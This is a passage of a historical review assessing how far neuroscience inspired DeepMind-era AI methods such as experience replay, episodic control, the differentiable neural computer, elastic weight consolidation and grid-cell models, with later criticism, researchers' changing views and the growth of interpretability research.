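Hassabis and colleagues write that experience replay was "directly inspired" by theories of how the brain's memory systems interact. The published record suggests that the method came mostly from engineering. Long-Ji Lin, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, reported testing it in *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (1991), four years before the theory of complementary learning systems appeared.

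*Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992) gives the fuller account of replay. Lin used replay because an ordinary learner uses each experience once and then discards it, which is wasteful when some experiences are rare and others, such as those that damage a robot, are expensive. Lin tested the idea in a simulated 25-by-25 grid, where an agent had to collect fifteen pieces of food and avoid four enemies. Agents with replay learned much faster than those without it, though they ended up about equally good.

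Lin also noticed that replay works better backwards. In the TD example with cues A and B, one forward pass through the first trial raises only B's value, to 0.5. A backward pass raises B's value to 0.5 first and then A's to 0.25. In 2006 the neuroscientists David Foster and Matthew Wilson reported that place cells in awake rats replay recent runs in reverse. This finding offers some validation for Lin's trick but could not have inspired it, because Lin's work came fourteen years earlier.

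DeepMind's own descriptions of neuroscience's influence on its Atari player changed over time. The first DQN paper, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), credited replay to Lin and cited no neuroscience. The 2015 paper, which added Hassabis, Kumaran and Legg as authors, called replay "biologically inspired" and cited the 1995 theory alongside Lin, though its methods section still credited Lin alone. By 2016 Kumaran was saying that the theory had inspired components of the Atari player.

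Hassabis knew the theory well and ran the company, so he may have favoured replay for biological reasons before 2013, which a reference list would not necessarily show. But DeepMind used Lin's method, and Lin had justified it without reference to the brain. "Directly inspired" is therefore too strong, and replay fits better under validation.

The 2017 paper overstates another parallel. It says that DQN improves when it replays "highly rewarding events" more often, much as the hippocampus seems to. But Silver, one of DQN's creators, explains in *Tutorial*, a 2016 slide deck, that the improved method ranks records by how surprising they are, measured by the size of the prediction error, so an unexpectedly bad outcome is replayed as much as an equally unexpected good one. The 2013 paper had already pointed to an engineering precedent, a 1993 method called prioritised sweeping.

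Programs can also break up correlated experience without replay. Silver describes running many copies of a program at once, each in a different part of the game, and training one shared network on all of them. An agent built this way averaged four times DQN's score, while an improved DQN with prioritised replay averaged three times. The two agents differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replay. Still, Parr names PPO as the most popular method in deep reinforcement learning in late 2025, and PPO learns from fresh batches of experience without a long-term store. A rat can be in only one place at a time, so it may need replay in a way that a computer does not. Shashua's 2012 objection that the brain's methods suit the brain's constraints applies well here.

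### Acting on a single memory

DQN uses its stored experiences only to train the network, not to choose moves. This makes the store a poor imitation of the hippocampus, which can guide behaviour after one experience. Episodic control addresses this limitation by choosing actions according to what happened in similar past situations.

Lengyel and Dayan (2007) proposed episodic control in *Hippocampal Contributions to Control* as a "third way" of choosing actions, beside planning ahead and following habits. Dayan was at the Gatsby Unit, and Máté Lengyel gave a Gatsby email address, though he listed posts in Budapest and Cambridge. They analysed a class of simple environments and concluded that episodic control should help most at the very start of learning. A planner with a poor model of the world makes mistakes that compound, and habits take many repetitions to form, but an animal that has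 found food once can do the same thing again.

Charles Blundell and colleagues at DeepMind, including Hassabis, turned this into a program in *Model-Free Episodic Control* (2016). They cited Lengyel and Dayan's work and thanked Dayan for discussions, so in this case there is documentary evidence for the claim of inspiration.

For each possible action, the program keeps a table of the situations in which it took that action and the highest total reward that ever followed each one. In a new situation, it finds the most similar entries in each table, averages their rewards, and takes the action with the highest average. Suppose the three closest matches, starting with the most similar, have rewards of 10, 4 and 7 in the table for "left" and 9, 8 and 1 in the table for "right". The averages are 7 and 6, so the program goes left. It doesn't have to gradually train a value network. But the choice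 is sensitive to what counts as similar. If the program used only the two closest matches, the averages would be 7 and 8.5, and it would go right.

The program learned from much less experience than standard deep reinforcement learning needed, both on Atari games and in Labyrinth, a set of three-dimensional mazes. Its advantage was greatest early in learning, as Lengyel and Dayan had predicted. This is better evidence for the 2017 paper's thesis than replay is, because theoretical neuroscientists worked out when the method should work before engineers built it.

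The rule of keeping the highest reward works poorly when outcomes are random. *Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks* (2018) describes episodic control as a method for nearly deterministic environments, where the same action leads to the same result. Under this rule, a slot machine that once paid out 100 would keep its value of 100 however often it paid nothing afterwards. The 2018 work therefore combined the table with DQN, using memory to speed up the slower network. *A Complementary Learning Systems Approach to Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) makes the related biological criticism that Blundell's program had no second, slow system working in parallel. Hassabis and colleagues had already suggested combining the two systems as a next step.

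### A memory outside the network

Working memory holds information for as long as a task requires it, such as a phone number between reading and dialling it. In the psychologist Alan Baddeley's model, a "central executive" directs separate stores for sounds and images. The LSTM (long short-term memory), the standard neural network for sequences in 2016, combined control and storage in the same units.

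Alex Graves and colleagues at DeepMind separated control from memory storage in the differentiable neural computer, published in *Nature* in 2016. A network called the controller uses an external table of numbers as its memory. It reads by attention, taking a weighted average of the table's rows. It can also erase rows and write new ones, and it tracks which rows are free and the order in which it filled them. The controller learns to manage this memory from examples, through backpropagation.

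The team trained the system on randomly generated networks of points and lines, then asked it to find routes on the London Underground. In training on route-following, it reached about 99 per cent accuracy on the hardest level after roughly a million examples, while the best LSTM reached about 37 per cent on the easiest level after almost two million. The system also learned to plan moves in a block puzzle. According to Hassabis and colleagues, critics had argued that such problems needed explicit symbols and were beyond neural networks.

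The transformer arrived a year later and soon displaced designs like this one, probably for practical reasons. The differentiable neural computer had to process a sequence step by step, because what it read depended on what it had already written. A transformer can look back at every earlier word, so it doesn't have to learn how to write to memory, and it avoids step-by-step processing in training. Both designs read by weighted average, but the transformer lacks the separate executive and store that the differentiable neural computer took from psychology. Many of today's AI agents restore that separation in ordinary software by writing notes to files and rereading them later.

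### Protecting old connections

The 2017 paper's evidence on continual learning concerns single synapses rather than whole memory systems. When a mouse learns a task, some of the small spines that carry its synapses grow, and many stay enlarged for months even while the animal learns other things. When researchers used light to shrink the enlarged spines, the mice forgot the task. This suggests that the brain protects old skills by making certain connections harder to change.

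James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind cited this research as the motive for elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which they introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). After a network has learned task A, the method estimates how much each connection matters to that task. While the network learns task B, it pays a penalty for changing the important ones:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i(θ_i − θ*_i)²

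L_B(θ) is the ordinary error on task B. θ_i is the current strength of connection i, and θ*_i is its strength at the end of task A. F_i, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the network's outputs on task A are to that connection. λ sets the weight of the old task relative to the new one, and Σ sums the penalties over all connections. With λ at 1, changing a connection's strength by 0.5 adds a penalty of 1.25 if its F is 10 and 0.0125 if its F is 0.1. Hassabis and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that holds each connection near its old strength, with stiffer springs on the more important connections.

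The idea of selective protection came from neuroscience, and the formula from statistics. Hassabis and colleagues said EWC allowed continual learning "at large scale", but later tests support a smaller claim. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the EWC work in a paper with the same title as the original, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They used images of handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels or rotating the images differently for each task. EWC greatly reduced forgetting compared with ordinary training, but slightly slowed the learning of new tasks. These tests are fairly easy because the ten possible answers stay the same throughout.

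Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias set a harder test in *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019). They split the ten digits into five pairs and trained a network on one pair after another. When they gave the network the pair each test image came from, EWC scored about 99 per cent, against 87 for ordinary training. When the network had to choose among all ten digits, EWC scored about 20 per cent, the same as ordinary training. A network that could classify only the last pair would also score 20 per cent, so EWC had preserved almost nothing useful from the earlier pairs. Replay scored about 91 per cent on the same ten-digit test. This version of replay used imitation digits generated by a second network, so it did not need to store the originals.

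EWC can preserve the connections that tell a 0 from a 1, but a network that never sees a 0 and a 9 in the same period of training has no chance to learn the difference. Replay gives it that chance by mixing old examples with new ones. This is why replay, an older and simpler idea from 1995, did far better than EWC, which was based on the latest images of synapses.

### Language models and amnesia

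The problem remained at the end of 2025, in a different form. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), most of them Google researchers, observe that large language models are largely static after release. A model can use what is in its current context, such as a document a user has pasted in, but this doesn't change its connections. They compare it to a person with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past and the last few minutes but forms no new long-term memories. Developers can train a model further, and they commonly apply McClelland's remedy manually by mixing in older data.

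Behrouz and colleagues propose building the remedy into the network. They point out that a transformer learns at only two speeds. Its attention responds to every new word, while the layers that hold its long-term knowledge stop changing when training ends. Their design, Hope, adds speeds in between. Some parts update often, so they adapt and forget quickly, while others update rarely and hold on to what they learn. A fast part can then partly recover lost knowledge with help from a slower one.

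They tested Hope on standard language tasks, learning new languages, learning new categories one after another, and answering questions about unfamiliar texts. They report promising results and describe their designs as proofs of concept. A widely used model that kept learning while in use would be stronger evidence.

The link to the brain is also loose. Behrouz and colleagues take their different speeds from brain waves, which range from under 1 cycle per second to about 150. But the frequency of a brain wave is how often groups of neurons are active together, and a synapse does not necessarily change at the same rate. Behrouz and colleagues also concentrate on the changes that happen during or soon after learning and leave out the replay of memories during sleep, although they call the sleep stage at least as important.

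## Criticism, later results and the authors' later views, 2018 to 2026

The psychologist Samuel Gershman made the most direct challenge to the 2017 paper's historical account in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024). He agreed that the brain had loosely inspired AI researchers, but argued that most ideas had gone from AI to neuroscience.

Gershman began with the plan to take principles from the brain without copying its wiring. Researchers can't find principles in recordings of neurons unless they know what kind of pattern to look for, and that knowledge has usually come from other fields. Neuroscientists took information theory from engineering, for example, and network models of memory from statistical physics. A defender of the paper could reply that inspiration is bound to be loose, since copying every detail of a brain would be pointless.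 Gershman accepted this but thought it left the claim of inspiration almost empty, because an engineer still needs a theory of the computation to choose which details to copy.

Hassabis and colleagues had traced convolutional networks to Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex. Gershman went back to the 1959 data, in which each "simple cell" responded to light in one small region of the visual field. These regions varied widely in shape and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees in size. In a convolutional network, by contrast, the units that detect a given feature are exact copies of one another, each shifted to a different place. Variety alone is weak evidence against such copies in the cortex, because a network can have many different filters. Hubel and Wiesel reported stronger evidence in 1974, when they found that the regions grow larger away from the centre of gaze, so cells in different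 places do differ.

Convolutional networks took their local filters from biology, but the unbiological assumption that every position shares the same filter made them practical. A filter covering 5 by 5 pixels fits in 576 positions on an image of 28 by 28. A separate filter for each position would have 14,400 connection strengths to learn, while a shared one has 25.

For TD learning, Gershman compared two publications by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, from 1981 and 1990. Both drew on largely the same animal experiments, but only the later one used the TD algorithm. If the experiments had been a powerful source of inspiration, he argued, Sutton and Barto should have found the algorithm in 1981. Instead, they spent the intervening years working out the structure of the engineering problem. His argument is suggestive but not decisive, since scientists often need years to see what a result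 implies, and the experiments may have kept them looking for a better algorithm. Gershman accepted that animal learning had inspired TD learning in a "fairly weak sense".

Much of this criticism is compatible with the 2017 paper, which had already conceded that neuroscience rarely supplied finished solutions. The disagreement is mainly about how much credit neuroscience deserves for less direct help.

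Gershman's alternative also resembles the paper's idea of validation. He advised researchers to look for convergence between engineers' algorithms and the brain's, as a clue that an algorithm is on the right track, at least for building humanlike intelligence. But he expected less from convergence than Hassabis and colleagues did. He considered it neither necessary nor sufficient for a good algorithm, and most useful when AI benchmarks cannot distinguish between candidate algorithms.

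He did think biology could guide engineers towards particular goals, such as saving energy. When Harvard created its Kempner Institute, he suggested that the directors limit its computing to the wattage of a light bulb, which is all a brain needs, but they did not do so.

### The dispute over grid cells

Convergence is informative only if engineers did not build in the resemblance. This became the central issue in a long argument about grid cells. A grid cell fires whenever an animal reaches any of many places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Many researchers think these cells help an animal keep track of its position from its own speed and direction, a process called path integration. The 2017 paper suggested that the brain might use similar codes to organise abstract concepts. In 2018 a DeepMind team that included Hassabis and Kumaran trained a neural network on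 path integration and reported that some of its units came to resemble grid cells.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested how often networks trained to track position develop grid-like units. They trained more than 11,000 networks to calculate position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square, given a starting position and a series of velocities. Most learned to do this to within 10 centimetres, but few developed anything like grid cells, even though a single grid-like unit was enough for a network to count and the team concentrated on settings that had worked for other researchers.

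Whether grids formed depended on how the network had to report its position. They formed when the programmers made each output unit respond most strongly around one spot and surrounded that spot with a ring of inhibition, but only with a narrow range of formulas. They did not form without the ring, or when the network gave coordinates instead. The output units stood for place cells in the hippocampus, which show no such ring. The programmers' settings also fixed the grid's spacing, and each network usually produced only one, whereas real animals have several. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that these models would almost certainly not have predicted grid cells if nobody had already discovered them.

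The best reply came from Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. They also criticized DeepMind's model. Its units scored no higher as grids than smoothed random noise, and it could not track its position outside the arena where it had trained. But they found that two simple changes helped. One was to prevent negative activity, which makes biological sense because neurons cannot have negative firing rates. The other was to keep the connections weak, which let the network keep working outside the arena.

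They also explained why hexagonal grids appear. The ring of inhibition favours wave-like patterns of one width. Requiring activity to be non-negative then favours combinations of three such waves at equal angles, which add up to a hexagonal grid. Three different network designs behaved as this theory predicts, and the trained networks matched recordings from animals better than hand-wired models did.

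The theory still requires the ring, so the two groups disagree more about whether the conditions are natural than about what happens in the networks. Schaeffer's group answered with two more papers in 2023. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* they repeated that networks almost never learn grids unless researchers insert them by other means. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* they argued that real grid cells probably have a different origin.

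In their review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington, of the Gatsby Unit and Oxford, considered the narrow settings a less serious problem, because a theory that works only within a certain range may still be right about a brain that operates in that range. They concluded that grid cells do serve path integration. All three reviewers found their account of the experimental evidence too strong, and they agreed to tone it down.

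That defence is more useful to neuroscientists than to engineers. Thousands of networks tracked their position well without grid cells, so a machine does not need the brain's solution. And if researchers have adjusted a network until it resembles the brain, they cannot then use the resemblance to validate the network.

### The bitter lesson

In 2019 Sutton, whose TD learning is the 2017 paper's best example, published *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay that many AI researchers took as a warning against projects like the paper's. He argued that researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first and is personally satisfying, but progress then levels off, and a more general method overtakes the program by using computing power that has become available in the meantime.

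His examples run from chess to computer vision. In 1997 a computer used massive search to defeat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Twenty years later, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that programmers gain nothing lasting by "building in how we think we think", and should build in only general methods of search and learning.

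Sutton's argument counts against part of the 2017 programme. He named space and objects among the things programmers should leave a machine to discover, while Hassabis and colleagues had praised networks designed to break scenes into objects and relations. The two sides were closer on planning, because Hassabis and colleagues wanted programs to learn their models of the world from experience, without strong assumptions handcrafted by the experimenter.

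Studying the brain might also reveal a general learning method, which is what Sutton wanted. His own examples are consistent with this. The Go programs learned to estimate the value of positions, as TD learners do, and he acknowledged that modern vision networks still use convolution, though this is the weaker example because convolution departs so far from the visual cortex. His essay gives a reason to be wary of copying what an adult brain already knows, but no reason to ignore research on how brains learn.

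### Defence and retreat in 2023

In March 2023 Botvinick and 26 other researchers publicly defended neuroscience's role in AI. In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023), they called neuroscience "an essential driver of progress" in AI and asked for investment in research that combines the fields. The group included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of deep learning, so the support came from AI researchers as well as neuroscientists.

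Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal would have to handle the physical world as skilfully as a real one. They wanted AI research to turn from games and language, which are especially well developed in people or unique to them, to the abilities that all animals share, which evolved over more than 500 million years. That is a sensible target, because a program can describe how to build a nest without being able to build one. But the fact that animals have these abilities does not show that neuroscience is the quickest way for engineers to reproduce them.

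Hassabis was less enthusiastic seven months later. MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM) marked its tenth anniversary that October with a discussion chaired by Tomaso Poggio, whose object-recognition program Hassabis had presented as a model in 2010. In the transcript, MIT CBMM's *CBMM10 Panel*, Hassabis still credited neuroscience with a "soup of ideas" that had helped AI, including replay and episodic memory. But he said AI systems were increasingly diverging from the brain. He saw room for more inspiration, particularly on memory, then added that "perhaps the peak of that has passed now".

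He said he had come to this view four or five years earlier, as researchers found that language models improved predictably with scale. That puts his change of mind in 2018 or 2019, within about two years of the *Neuron* paper.

In 2010, Hassabis's main example of something engineers should learn from the brain was the step from images to abstract knowledge. By 2023 he accepted that there was "this other way to do it". He explained this by comparing the internet to coal and oil in the Industrial Revolution. In his view, people without those fuels would have had to go straight to nuclear or solar power, and AI researchers without the internet would likewise have had to solve harder problems, such as how a machine can form abstract concepts by acting in the world.

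Geoffrey Hinton, the Gatsby Unit's first director, had believed for 50 years that making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better, but he stopped believing this. Engineers can make many copies of a digital network that behave identically, and such networks store more knowledge in fewer connections than a brain does. Hinton suspected that they were a better form of intelligence, one that could not have evolved because it uses too much energy.

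He made an exception for "fast weights", connections that change rapidly and temporarily, which he thought AI still needed to borrow. Today's hardware is poorly suited to them because it saves time by applying the same connections to many inputs at once, which is impossible if each input changes the connections differently.

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, thought perhaps one, two or three more big ideas were left to borrow from neuroscience. He said finding them would take "incredible taste", because neuroscience has produced a vast number of facts, most of which may not matter to an engineer. Gershman made much the same point a few months later.

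Hassabis and Sutskever also doubted that bodies posed a special obstacle. Sutskever argued that robots had lagged because they were expensive and produced little data, and Hassabis expected realistic simulations and large farms of robot arms to help. If they are right, AI systems built with the methods that worked for language could pass much of the embodied Turing test.

Hassabis has since described neuroscience mainly as an early influence. In a conversation at Stanford, published in June (McDowell, 2026), he said he had studied the brain partly to find ideas for algorithms. He said that, scientifically, the effectiveness of transformers for language was "probably the only surprise" of the past 15 years. It was a large surprise for anyone who had expected language to require a body or a simulated world. Hassabis thinks the models may get some grounding from human testers, whose judgements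 of the answers reflect their own experience of the world.

### Did neuroscience become indispensable?

In 2017 Hassabis and colleagues predicted that ideas from neuroscience would become "increasingly indispensable" for closing the gap between machines and people. They named four areas: understanding the physical world, learning from few examples, transferring knowledge to new situations, and planning.

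On physical understanding, "Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence" cited infants' early grasp of objects and number, and DeepMind networks that predicted how balls would bounce and collide. General models have since acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge from text and images, but physical skill has come more slowly. At MIT in 2023, Hassabis described DeepMind's newest general robot system as still far from generally capable. He proposed simulations and more data as remedies, neither of which depends on research into infants' minds.

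The paper's test of learning from few examples was to recognise an unfamiliar handwritten character after seeing it once. Language models can now pick up many new tasks from a few examples in a prompt. Hinton argued at MIT that people had exaggerated the brain's advantage in such learning by comparing an MIT undergraduate, who has years of knowledge, with a network that had learned nothing. When the network has comparable knowledge, he argued, the difference in how much data each needs is much smaller. On this account, the remedy was more prior training, which can be done without a new theory of human learning.

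Transfer was an odd choice for the forecast, because the authors admitted that nobody knew how people do it and that the question was "relatively unexplored" in neuroscience. DeepMind's best example at the time was a network that used what it had learned in one video game to learn another faster. In 2026 a single model can write software, translate a letter and prove a theorem, largely because developers trained one system on a very wide range of material.

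Progress in planning has the strongest claim to a biological origin. "Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence" described rats that pause at a junction while their hippocampus replays the possible routes, and it called flexible, creative planning perhaps the hardest challenge in AI. Hassabis still listed planning as a weakness in 2023. By 2026 AI agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and Hassabis told his Stanford audience that they had become genuinely useful that year. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, which was influenced by research on animals. But that influence dates from the 1980s and was already listed in the paper among neuroscience's past contributions.

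None of these advances seems to have depended on a new discovery about the brain. AI companies now publish less about their methods than they did in 2017, so some borrowing may have gone unreported. But Hassabis, who runs one of those companies and has good reason to notice such borrowing, described neuroscience's influence as past its peak, so the forecast was wrong about the direction of change.

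### Studying machines as if they were brains

The paper's prediction that analysing AI systems with the methods of neuroscience would become a growing part of AI development has held up much better. Hassabis and colleagues observed that these systems were often "black boxes" whose workings even their makers understood poorly. They proposed studying them by methods such as recording from single units, imaging the activity of whole networks and disabling selected parts, an approach they called "virtual brain analytics".

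One method they described comes from vision research. A neuroscientist maps which patterns of light make a cell fire. An AI researcher can do the same with an artificial unit, and can also generate the image that activates it most. Unlike a neuroscientist studying a brain, the AI researcher can inspect every connection in the network and change it at will.

At MIT in 2023, Hassabis argued that AI should now take methods of analysis from neuroscience. He singled out Chris Olah's research at Anthropic on what AI models represent internally, and wanted about 100 times more work of this kind. He urged universities to take it up instead of competing to build the largest models, and said that the leading companies would give them access. He also wanted rigorous tests of behaviour. DeepMind had built a virtual laboratory called Psychlab for such tests and modelled some early experiments on those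 for rats. One urgent question was whether a model could deceive people, and researchers would first have to define deception in a way they could test.

Interpretability, the study of AI systems' internal workings, has grown considerably since 2017. Recordings from single units can be hard to interpret because an artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic's researchers addressed this with dictionary learning, which separates the activity of many neurons into "features", patterns that each tend to stand for one concept. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), they described a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. When they turned it up far beyond its normal level, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

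Dictionary learning owes something to research on vision, since Bruno Olshausen and David Field used a similar method in 1996 to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. The experiment resembles stimulating part of a brain to see what changes. Such interventions matter because researchers can know what a neuron responds to without knowing whether the network needs it. In some of the networks that had learned path integration, researchers found that units with striped firing patterns seemed to keep track of position, and that the networks could do this without the grid cells.
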